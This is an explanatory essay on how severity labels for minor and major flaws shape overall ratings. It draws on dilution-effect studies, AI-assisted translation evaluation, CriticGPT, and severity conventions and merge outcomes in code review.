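In the experiments so far, every item was relevant to the judgement. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) added irrelevant details about a person to information that did predict the person's behaviour, and reported that people's predictions became less extreme. This is the *dilution effect*. Some researchers use the name more broadly. Eden (2012), in *How Do We Prefer Our Candidates?*, applies it to mediocre items that lower people's opinion of a list of excellent ones, an effect closer to the presenter's paradox.

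Many minor flaws are irrelevant to the most important question about an output. For example, mixing single and double quotation marks in code has no bearing on whether a function blocks unauthorized access to a folder. If the dilution effect applies to raters, listing the mixed quotation marks alongside a security hole would make their verdict milder.

Yet the basic dilution effect may not be reliable. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered replication, with its plan fixed before data collection, in which 796 people predicted students' grade averages. Some saw only information that pointed to a high or low average, and others also saw irrelevant details, such as that the student describes himself as cheerful. The study used a strong contrast between high and low students and a variety of irrelevant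 details, and found no evidence of dilution. It tested only grade predictions, so the effect may exist elsewhere, but its sample was much larger than those of early studies and its setting was close to the original idea.

Other researchers accept that irrelevant details can change judgements but dispute the reason. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that such details change how typical of a group a person seems. They argue that the original details diluted predictions by making the person seem less typical, and that details that make the person seem more typical can remove or reverse the effect. On this account, untidy formatting could make insecure code look worse, since a careless programmer might produce both. A trivial complaint about an otherwise polished function, however, could make a security warning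 about it seem less plausible.

In conversation, people assume that what others tell them is relevant, so they can also give weight to a detail because someone chose to mention it. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption causes part of the dilution. Its participants judged a product less extremely when irrelevant information accompanied the favourable or unfavourable facts. A rater who receives a list of flaws has the same reason to assume that every item deserves some weight. If this explanation is right, another remedy besides changing the penalties could be to tell raters plainly that some comments have no bearing on the overall rating.

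## What happens when an AI supplies the flaw labels

Raters who list flaws themselves have seen each one and decided how serious it is. An AI critic's list can include flaws the rater would have missed, trivial ones, and ones that don't exist. Each flaw usually comes with a severity, either as a label or in the wording of the comment, before the rater has formed a view.

One wrong label can change which output wins. At a ratio of 1:10, the untidy file function loses 6 points and the insecure one loses 10, so the untidy one wins. But if an AI critic labels the unused import as major, the untidy function loses 15 points, and the insecure one wins unless the rater corrects the label.

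### How a model's list differs from a person's

Models and people mark different errors and label severity differently. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) compared the translation errors marked by human annotators and by Llama 3.3 70B. The people marked about 9,000 major errors and 15,500 minor ones, while the model marked 18,900 major and 18,700 minor. Under the usual weights of 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, the model's error lists would give the translations almost twice as many penalty points. When the researchers had the model write 256 lists and kept the one most similar to the rest, the excess fell to about 40 percent.

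Some models diverge much further. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per segment on average and called 6 of them major, roughly six times the experts' rate. Only 15 percent of its major marks matched a known major error. People mislabel errors too. The human expert in the comparison found 65 percent of the known major errors, or 54 percent excluding those the expert rated clearly below major.

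Models seem least reliable on minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* measures how much two annotators' marks overlap, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For major errors, two people scored 0.45, while a model and a person scored between 0.31 and 0.43. For minor errors, two people scored 0.33, but a model and a person scored only 0.12 to 0.17. The best models come close to a second human annotator on major errors but mark quite different minor errors, which decide the comparison when neither output has a major flaw.

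### Translation raters who start from an AI's marks

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested how such a list affects overall ratings. They had 21 professional translators judge the English-to-German translations from the unaided ESA study with error marks already on the screen. GPT-4 had supplied the marks and a severity for each. It tended to mark too much, which the researchers wanted because deleting a false mark is quicker than finding a missed error. The translators could delete, move, relabel or add marks. They then set the score from 0 to 100 without a suggestion from the AI.

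| | Errors per segment | Share labelled major | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided ESA raters | 0.45 | 37% | 81.8 |
| AI's marks before editing | 1.51 | 45% | none |
| ESA raters who edited the AI's marks | 1.63 | 46% | 76.7 |

When the AI had marked one error in a segment, raters made no edits 62 percent of the time and deleted the error 28 percent of the time. When it had marked none, they also marked none in 88 percent of segments. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI misses few errors, but raters may also search less carefully when nothing is highlighted.

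Raters changed the severity in about 12 percent of cases (11 percent in the paper's text), raising it in 60 percent of those changes and lowering it in 40 percent. The AI had labelled more errors minor than major, so there were more labels to raise, and the split doesn't mean that raters were much harsher than the AI. If the 12 percent is a share of all the AI's marks, raters raised about 13 percent of the minor labels and lowered about 11 percent of the major ones. The interface may explain even that small difference. Repeated clicks on a highlight raise its severity and then remove the highlight, so lowering a label seems to take more work than raising one.

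The study doesn't show whether raters kept most labels because they agreed with them or because they deferred to the AI. To find out, the researchers would have had to mislabel some errors on purpose.

### Three times as many errors, five points lower

With minor and critical flaws weighted 1:5, the flaws listed by unaided raters average 1.1 penalty points per segment, and those listed by AI-assisted raters average 4.6. The penalty roughly quadrupled, but the points raters took off a perfect score rose only from 18.2 to 23.3.

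The mean score fell by 5.1 points, much less than it would have if raters had deducted a fixed amount for each error. The unaided ESA study implied deductions of up to 27 points for a major error and 5 to 6 for a minor one. At those rates, the extra errors would have lowered the mean by about 19 points, and even at half those rates by more than 9.

The attention checks show the same pattern. The researchers again replaced part of some translations with random words. Unaided raters marked an average of 1.86 errors in the damaged translations and AI-assisted raters marked 4.48, but both groups gave these translations a mean score of 52.6.

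Raters may still add up flaws. The extra errors may have been milder than those unaided raters had already marked, so "major" covered less serious problems in the longer list. Unaided raters also lowered scores for errors they noticed but didn't mark, so some of the AI's marks may have recorded problems that had already lowered the scores. In either case, weights estimated from unaided raters' lists would give the wrong score when applied to lists that an AI helped write.

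The effect of the AI's marks on the score is uncertain because the two conditions used different raters. Even among unaided raters, the group that marked more errors gave a mean score 2.7 points higher than the other group. The 5.1-point drop could therefore partly reflect stricter translators. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the highlights drew raters' attention to what was wrong. To test this, the same raters would need to score some segments with the AI's marks and others without them.

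### Agreement that comes from a shared list

Raters who saw the AI's marks agreed more with each other and with their own earlier scores. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same segment rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between one rater's scores on two occasions, up to two months apart, rose from 0.222 to 0.486. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to raters starting from the same list of errors, and regard it as a sign of better ratings.

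But a shared list of flaws would increase agreement among raters even if the list were wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, make this point about earlier studies that measured quality by agreement between people who had all seen the same suggestions. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation study, GPT-4's own translations ranked highest both by GPT-4's error marks and by the scores of the raters who used them. They acknowledge that their method favours systems built on the model that marks the errors. The same risk applies when developers train a critic and the model it reviews from the same starting point, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

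*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to establish an effect, but if a shared critique does pull ratings together, it could hide the objection of a single reviewer who thinks a flaw is disqualifying.

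### Whether raters catch the AI's mistakes

Raters who see an AI's flaw labels can go wrong by accepting a false flaw or by missing one the AI didn't label. The attention checks tested for the second error, because the AI's marks deliberately left out the random words. AI-assisted raters marked the random words in 71 percent of cases, against 56 percent for unaided raters. However, they scored the damaged version below the original in only 76 percent of cases, against 86 percent for unaided raters. The two groups had different raters, which could again explain part of the gap.

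Missed errors also seem to have made raters trust the AI's other marks less. They accepted 84 percent of its marks in the document just before an attention check and 73 percent in the document just after. A missed error is only weak evidence that the next mark is false, so raters may have wrongly rejected some marks. The amount of editing stayed steady throughout the task, so there is no sign that raters became complacent.

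Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested whether raters accept false flaws. At Google, professional translators who regularly use MQM reviewed existing lists of errors without knowing who had written them. They kept 81 to 83 percent of their own earlier marks unchanged, 62 to 67 percent of another translator's, and about 48 percent of an automatic system's. People working from scratch also marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic system did. An AI's list is therefore longer than a rater's own only if the rater marks few errors when working alone.

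The researchers then planted false errors in one document for each language pair. They picked one or two words at random where none of three translators had marked an error, and labelled them major. Raters left 12.8 percent of these labels unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8 percent in English-to-German. A few raters accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8 percent, and the median rates were 8.8 and 13.5 percent.

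Each planted error that a rater keeps as major takes 5 points off the translation. In the German data, this averages about 1.2 points per planted error, slightly more than the deduction for a genuine minor error. Raters can also easily reject a random word marked as an error, and they would probably keep a false security warning in confident technical language more often. However, these translators never gave an overall score, so Riley and colleagues can't show whether the false errors would have lowered it.

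### Why people accept or reject suggestions

Beck and colleagues tested what makes people correct an AI. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors. They call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection.

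Some workers also had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones than the other workers. Overall they were slightly more accurate (68 against 66 percent), but a statistical model that accounted for other factors found no difference. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the requirement as harmful. If rating tools work the same way, requiring a reason for every deleted comment or lowered severity would leave more of the critic's labels in place, whether or not they are right.

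Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing three wrong figures at the start. This last result seems to conflict with the drop in acceptance after an AI miss in the translation study. But Zouhar and colleagues looked at the next document, while Beck and colleagues averaged over seven later tables, so a brief loss of trust could produce both results.

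Workers' success at catching errors depended most on whether they could check them on the screen. They caught 82 percent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Raters may likewise find it easier to reject a false complaint about spelling than one about security. However, all the workers saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made them more or less accurate.

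### Longer reviews that miss the same bugs

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had developers review programs with planted bugs, starting either from a ChatGPT review or from scratch. It analyzed 24 reviews per condition. On average, ChatGPT's reviews listed 8.8 issues, and developers kept 7.1 of them. These developers' final reviews listed 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for developers who worked alone.

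The median review found half the planted bugs, whether developers started from a ChatGPT review or worked alone. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42 percent of the planted bugs, so developers who started from these reviews added few. They also tended to comment on the lines ChatGPT had flagged, while those who worked alone collectively covered more of the code.

Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (must be fixed before approval). The planted bugs averaged 2.2, the extra issues developers found on their own averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues averaged 1.6. A rater who counted issues would rate the code lower after reading ChatGPT's review, though it revealed no more of the serious bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Today's models would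 probably catch more of the planted bugs, but better AI reviews might make reviewers even less inclined to look elsewhere.

An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found a clearer benefit. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50 percent more when they saw a model's critiques. They used about as many model critiques as the number of flaws people found without help, so they came up with only about half as many flaws of their own. The critiques therefore partly replaced their search as well as adding to it.

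### CriticGPT and the cost of nitpicks

McAleese and colleagues faced the problem of weighing flaws when they trained CriticGPT, because they needed people to rate its critiques. They consider how to compare two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other says nothing false, but it misses the serious bug and raises only two minor quibbles. The first is arguably more useful despite its error.

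The contractors compared four critiques at a time and answered separate questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions covered whether the critique caught a known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it had at least one nitpick, whether it had at least one invented problem, and how concise it was. The contractors then rated how good each critique was relative to the others, with no set weight for each kind of fault.

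Contractors answered the nitpick question on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), with 4 for unsure, so a critique with one nitpick gets the same answer as one with ten. The instructions told them to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but they had to decide for themselves how many nitpicks would offset finding a serious bug. Their overall ratings then trained the reward model that shaped CriticGPT, so how they made this trade-off influenced how many nitpicks it wrote.

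Contractors agreed far more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick, which makes sense because whether a comment is trivial depends on what the reader cares about. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when judging critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code. They agreed more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it.

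A critic can't easily avoid nitpicks by being more thorough. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. They controlled this trade-off by having CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length bonus × number of comments

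A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more flaws but also raise more unwarranted complaints. The bonus is the same for a comment about a security hole as for one about a variable name, so only the reward model's score can reflect the difference in severity. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which bonus size would produce the best training data, because testing this would require a separate set of human ratings for each size.

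The CriticGPT results suggest how contractors weighed nitpicks. On code with bugs that a person had already found, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, even though the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, they removed many of the comments, which left fewer nitpicks. These edited critiques beat the unaided human ones 60 percent of the time, so removing nitpicks did not make contractors like them any more than CriticGPT's own, and the difference between 60 and 63 percent is small enough to be chance. Contractors seem to have cared more about finding problems than about avoiding trivial ones, despite the instructions, though length and style could also have affected their choices.

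CriticGPT's comments don't have severity labels, so a rater has to infer severity from the tone. In the file example, the critic's review of the insecure function ends with "these issues must be addressed", which gives the faulty path check the same weight as the two overstated complaints.

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques improve verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help significantly, apparently because it couldn't find the bugs either.

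### A second look at "flawless" answers

The result closest to ordinary rating comes from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time.

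The 24 percent and 6 percent rates cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques quadruple the number of bad answers raters catch. The 24 percent applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6 percent seems to apply to "flawless" answers in general. Suppose the critic flagged 25 out of 100 "flawless" answers, including all 6 that a second rater would mark down anyway. The rate among flagged answers would then be 6/25, or 24 percent, even if the critique had no effect on anyone's judgement.

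The contractors with a critique were also asked whether it had found a serious problem, while the raters without one rated the answer. If contractors accepted some invented or overstated problems, the 24 percent would be too high as a measure of real flaws, and McAleese and colleagues don't report an independent check. A clean comparison would take only the answers the critic flagged and randomly show the critique to half the raters. Experts could then check whether the problems were real.

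McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If every rater sees the same overstated complaint, they will tend to err in the same direction, and collecting more ratings won't average out the error.

### An experiment that changes only the label

All the studies so far changed several things at once, such as which flaws raters saw, how many there were and what the comments said about them. No published experiment seems to have changed only the severity label on one flaw and measured the overall rating. Riley and colleagues came closest with their planted errors, but these were all labelled major and the raters gave no overall score.

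Other labels can change ratings on their own. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, participants gave a mean overall evaluation of 3.90 when the label named a human source and 3.14 when it named an AI. In the code-review study *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four fixed pieces of code, and the researchers randomly varied whether the page described the author as junior or senior and whether it said the author had used AI. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. Neither study shows how a severity label would affect ratings, because that label is a claim about the flaw itself. The code-review design would need little change to test one.

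Researchers could take outputs that each have one known flaw, with a severity that experts have agreed on beforehand. Every rater would see the same output and the same description of the flaw, but the label would randomly be minor or major. Some labels would therefore be wrong. The mean ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Experts' view of the flaw | Labelled minor | Labelled major |
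|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 70 |
| Major | 65 | 50 |

Ratings differ across both columns and rows, which suggests that raters respond to both the label and the flaw. Changing the label from minor to major lowers the rating by 10 points for a minor flaw and 15 for a major one, an average of 12.5. Changing the flaw from minor to major lowers it by 15 points with a minor label and 20 with a major one, an average of 17.5. The two averages add up to the 30-point gap between a correctly labelled minor flaw and a correctly labelled major one, so the label would account for about 40 percent of the gap.

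To measure the effect on the weight ratio, the researchers could add different numbers of minor flaws to each output. They should also ask some raters for a score before showing them the label, then let them revise it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends a similar order, showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. If scores given before raters see the label differ much less between labels than scores given afterward, developers could reduce the bias by showing the critic's labels later.

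The experiment could be fairly small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 ratings per label would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, or somewhat more if each rater scores many outputs. The researchers would have to keep wrong labels rare, because raters who notice several may stop trusting the correct ones.

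## Nits, blocking comments and approval in code review

Programmers have long labelled the mistakes in each other's code by severity and then judged the code as a whole. Before a change is merged into a project's shared code, a colleague usually reads it, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for more work. GitHub users call the proposed change a pull request, and Google's engineers call it a changelist, or CL. As in ESA, one person lists the flaws and judges the whole, but the result is a yes or a no instead of a score out of 100.

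### How a change passes with its nits open

Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends labelling comments by severity. "Nit" marks a minor thing that the author should technically do but that "won't hugely impact things". "Optional" marks a good idea that isn't strictly required, and "FYI" marks something to think about for the future. Without such labels, authors may take every comment as mandatory.

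Conventional Comments, a public specification for wording review comments, separates how trivial a comment is from whether it holds up the change. A "nitpick" is a trivial request based on preference and "non-blocking by nature". A "todo" is also small and trivial, but necessary. Reviewers can mark a comment "(blocking)" if it "should prevent the subject under review from being accepted, until it is resolved", or "(non-blocking)" if it should not prevent acceptance. If they mark it "(if-minor)", the author should act only if the fix turns out to be small.

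In code review, a reviewer can require the author to fix a trivial flaw, an option that translation scorecards don't have. Conventional Comments has an optional "typo" label that works like "todo", so if a reviewer applies it to the misspelt comment in the untidy file function, the author must correct it. If the reviewer calls the misspelling a nitpick instead, the author can ignore it.

The reviewer then decides whether to approve the whole change. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* says that in some situations "a reviewer should give LGTM/Approval even though they are also leaving unresolved comments", where LGTM means "looks good to me". *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones*, a guide for contributors to the Chromium browser, suggests "LGTM with nits" when an established contributor's change has only minor issues, because another round of review can delay someone in a distant time zone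 by a full day. Google's general standard, quoted by Willison (2019), is to favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system being worked on", even if it isn't perfect.

Under a literal reading of the convention, a reviewer approves a change if it has no blocking comments and otherwise sends it back. The outcomes below for the two file functions assume that the reviewer notices the faulty path check and marks it as blocking.

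| Change | Nits | Blocking comments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawless function | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| The untidy function | 6 | 0 | Approve |
| The untidy function with four more nits | 10 | 0 | Approve |
| The insecure function | 0 | 1 | Request changes |
| The insecure function after the author fixes the path check | 0 | 0 | Approve |

In code review, a blocking comment vetoes approval, but nits have a weight of zero, so ten of them give the same outcome as none. By contrast, a translation scorecard with a veto still deducts points for minor errors in texts that aren't vetoed.

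The veto is also temporary. The author fixes the path check, the reviewer looks again, and the change goes in. A strict rule therefore does little harm, since refusing a change over one serious flaw usually adds a round of review and doesn't waste the whole piece of work. A rater comparing two finished chatbot answers can't send one back to be fixed.

Large organisations often require several approvals for a code change. Google's book on software engineering describes three kinds, including one from a colleague who checks that the code is correct and understandable and one from an owner of that part of the codebase. Refusing any one of them blocks the change, so the approvals combine by the conjunctive rule.

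Nits take time even when they carry no weight. According to *Critique*, a chapter on Google's code review tool, an author has to deal with every unresolved comment, though a reply is enough. In *Nitpicking in code reviews wastes time*, Lew (2026) counts the minutes the reviewer spends writing each nit as well as the author's response, and argues that a nit wastes both people's time if the change it asks for has almost no value.

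### When nits block, and when blocking comments look like nits

The convention considers each comment separately, so it offers no guidance on a change with forty nits. In *How do you know when a code review is "done"?*, the developer asankah proposes blocking a change only over a comment that would improve the code by at least half a letter grade. Under this rule, six comments worth a tenth of a grade each would not block a change, although together they are worth more than half a grade.

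Google's standard applies to the change as a whole, which leaves more room for small faults to add up. A reviewer could reject a short change because its small faults together would make the codebase worse, without calling any one of them serious. Reviewers may also insist on nits because, as Lew observes, it is hard to let something go when you can prove that the code is suboptimal. But on matters of taste, according to the copy of Google's standard in Slab's *Google Code Review*, reviewers should accept the author's preference if the author can show that several approaches are equally valid.

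"Nit" means different things at different companies. At the software company Doppler (2024), a nit requires a change, and the label only means that the change is minimal. A Doppler engineer who moved to a team with Google's habits would see colleagues merge code without making changes that Doppler would require. Graphite, which sells code-review tools, argues in *What are nits* that the word has become too broad because it covers both stylistic preferences and any non-blocking comment.

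A reviewer may also call a serious objection a nit to avoid sounding harsh. A reviewer who writes "Nit: this would also match /safedir-private" is reporting a security hole but, under the convention, giving the author permission to leave it there. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. GitHub doesn't prevent it because it makes only the reviewer's verdict on the whole pull request explicit, as mkropat (2024) complains in *Banish the word "nitpick" from code reviews*. mkropat would replace the word with finer grades, such as required before merging, required soon afterwards, and worth revisiting at some point.

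### What developers do with each kind of comment

Most review comments don't concern bugs. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 75 percent concern maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to read and change, and 25 percent concern what the code does. The replacement code that reviewers suggest shows a similar balance. In *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025), 48.5 percent of suggestions were general improvements, 26.4 percent changed documentation, 17.1 percent changed style, and the remaining 8 percent or so fixed a defect. A rater who counted comments would therefore mostly be counting minor ones.

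*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* describes a survey by Turzo and Bosu in which practitioners ranked comments on functional defects, input validation, logic, interfaces and the choice of solution as the most useful, above those on documentation, code organisation and visual layout. Developers' priorities are different when they decide which comments to act on.

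Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers (GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex) left on 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked its thread as resolved or wrote that they had fixed the problem. The table shows what percentage of comments were useful, both for comments about what the code does (functional) and for comments about how easy it is to maintain. The bottom row combines the published counts.

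| | Functional comments | Maintainability comments |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made code fix | 74.4 | 76.1 |
| Without one | 61.3 | 67.0 |
| All | 67 | 74 |

Developers acted on maintainability comments somewhat more often than on functional ones, partly because more of them came with code the developer could apply directly (67 percent against 42 percent). A ready-made fix was the strongest predictor of resolution. Developers resolved comments with no explanation most often, at 84 percent, because these mostly concerned documentation, layout and naming, where the fix is obvious. AI reviewers may also be wrong about bugs more often than about spelling. So the high rate for small matters probably reflects how easy they are to fix more than how much developers care about them.

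Resolution was also hard to predict. A model that used each comment's length, clarity, type of explanation and other features had an AUC of 0.58, meaning it ranked a comment that developers acted on above one they didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's dates are unclear. Cynthia and colleagues say they limited the data to changes made before the end of 2023, but one of the AI reviewers they looked for appeared only in December 2024.

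Atlassian, which makes software for developers, also found no connection between how serious a comment was and whether developers acted on it. Its 2025 study, *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, used GPT-4.1 to sort about 4,000 comments from its own projects and 1,000 from open-source ones. Developers resolved between 36 and 43 percent of its AI reviewer's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved fewer comments on design, which often need broader changes or more discussion. The maintainability category includes both documentation and security vulnerabilities, so the study can't show whether developers treat a security hole differently from a missing docstring.

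Atlassian's figure of roughly 40 percent is lower than the 55 to 73 percent for the three AI reviewers in the Python projects partly because the studies used different measures. Atlassian looked for changes to the code, while Cynthia and colleagues mostly relied on someone clicking "resolve". A 2024 study of Google's automated reviewer, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, also looked for later changes to the code and found about 40 percent.

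### Comments on merged and rejected changes

If nits don't affect the decision, they should be no more common in rejected changes than in merged ones. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) covers 19,450 review comments on 3,177 pull requests written by AI agents. A language model sorted the comments into twelve themes, matching a human's label 79 percent of the time. The largest theme, at 38.5 percent, was what the code does and how its features work. Restructuring made up 14 percent, documentation 11.4 percent, style 10.3 percent and security 2.9 percent.

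Haider and Zimmermann found that style comments made up 10.6 percent of the comments on merged changes and 8.9 percent of those on changes closed without merging. Documentation comments were also more common on merged changes, at 13.0 percent against 10.1 percent, but testing comments were slightly less common there.

| Main theme of the review | Share of 2,035 merged changes | Share of 483 rejected changes | Merged, out of all with this theme |
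|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 12.5% | 6.4% | 89% |
| Security | 3.1% | 5.6% | 70% |
| Build and configuration | 1.6% | 3.1% | 68% |
| All themes | 100% | 100% | 81% |

The pattern fits the convention, but it doesn't show that nits are harmless. Reviewers who have decided to reject a change have little reason to correct its documentation, so a documentation complaint may be a sign that they already approve of the rest. Haider and Zimmermann similarly suggest that reviewers spend time on refinement once the core logic is sound.

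Most changes whose reviews mainly concerned security were still merged, presumably after the author fixed the problem or convinced the reviewer that there wasn't one, which is how a temporary veto should work. The differences for security and configuration are also based on only about 27 and 15 rejected changes, and Haider and Zimmermann didn't correct for testing many themes at once.

### Severity labels in AI reviewers

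An AI reviewer can write many more nits than a colleague would. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT averaged 7.21 comments per review. The researchers planned to classify the comments that no human had made as meaningful or not, but dropped the yes-or-no classification partly because some comments weren't wrong, only generic and impossible to act on. Severity labels don't fit these comments, which are neither false alarms nor reports of minor flaws that anyone could fix.

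Anthropic's Code Review, which runs several AI agents over a pull request, follows the human convention almost exactly. *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* defines "Normal", the most serious level, as a bug that the author should fix before merging, and "Nit" as a minor issue worth fixing but not blocking. A third label marks bugs that were in the code before the change. Other Anthropic documents call the top level "Important". The tool sorts its findings by severity and shows important ones in red and nits in yellow.

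The tool labels flaws but leaves the decision to people. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool's automated check always ends with a neutral result, so even an important finding doesn't block a merge unless the team sets up its own rule.

Teams can also limit how many minor findings they see. The sample instructions in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* reserve "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, treat style and naming as nits, and allow at most five nits per review. Under the usual convention, this cap removes nothing that affects the decision. But for someone who adds up penalties, it has the same effect as MQM's limit of five errors per segment, because a change with six nits looks the same as one with sixty.

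Severity levels are no easier to tell apart in code review than in translation. Anthropic's documentation illustrates a nit with a function that silently returns 0 when it receives a malformed expiry time. This is a security hole if other code treats 0 as "never expires", but an inconvenience if it treats 0 as "already expired". A reviewer who trusted the yellow nit marker might not check how other code treats 0.

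Atlassian's Rovo Dev instead filters comments by type. It focuses on readability, bugs and maintainability because developers most often act on those issues. On Atlassian's internal projects, only 0.6 percent of its comments raised no issue. The share of its comments that were about bugs was 2.8 times that of human reviewers, who wrote relatively more about readability.

There is little evidence about whether labels or caps improve developers' attention. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because people rarely give explicit feedback on automated comments. Google's developers gave feedback on about 10 percent of the automated comments in its review system and 2 percent of those in the code editor, although they hovered over about half of the editor comments.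 A developer who gives no feedback may have agreed with the finding, ignored it or never read it. No published experiment seems to have compared how many serious findings developers fix with and without the nits.

An older worry is that nits crowd out serious comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study that classed 44.47 percent of review comments as not useful, and describes reviewers who comment on coding style but not on critical problems. But the cause could instead be large changes or inexperience, because a reviewer who can't follow the logic can still comment on the indentation.

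### Working patches that maintainers refuse

Under the convention, a change that works and has only stylistic faults should pass. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems in which an AI agent writes a patch and automated tests decide whether it works. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, and either accepted it or requested changes.

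To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted 34 percent of the time therefore scores 50 percent. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the automated tests' pass rate, and roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

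METR recorded only the maintainers' main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and others failed on code quality alone, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The refusals over code quality depart from the simplest version of the convention, but the recorded reasons don't show whether the maintainers objected to one serious quality problem or to nits that added up.

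The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent. METR then counted every patch above 80 percent as a pass, which should have included most patches refused only for minor flaws. The AI scores were still roughly half those from the tests, which suggests that many refusals were for more serious problems.

The human patches show the opposite pattern. The maintainers rated about 85 percent of them at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, but accepted only 68 percent. So perhaps one in six was close to acceptable and still refused, which METR takes as a sign of subjective judgement in the last stage of review.

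METR cautions that the maintainers had no automated checks available, the issues were old, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human contributor would. It adds that the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and that better instructions might remove many of the quality problems.

### Merges and resolved comments as training labels

Developers of coding models can collect thousands of merge decisions without paying raters, but a merge records only the outcome. The untidy function with six nits would get the same label as a flawless one, or one that the reviewer approved without reading properly. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites work estimating that 14 percent of reviews are shallow.

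A merged change may also have started out with a serious flaw. If a developer trains a model on the author's first version and the final decision, the insecure file function counts as a success, because the author fixed the path check before the merge. Only the intermediate versions and the blocking comment would show that the reviewer had refused the first version.

Rejections are ambiguous too. Haider and Zimmermann note that projects sometimes close pull requests because of maintenance or archiving rather than technical faults. If the 68 percent acceptance rate for human patches is any guide, a second reviewer would refuse about one in three changes that the first merged. Where projects have different standards, collecting more decisions would not remove the disagreement.

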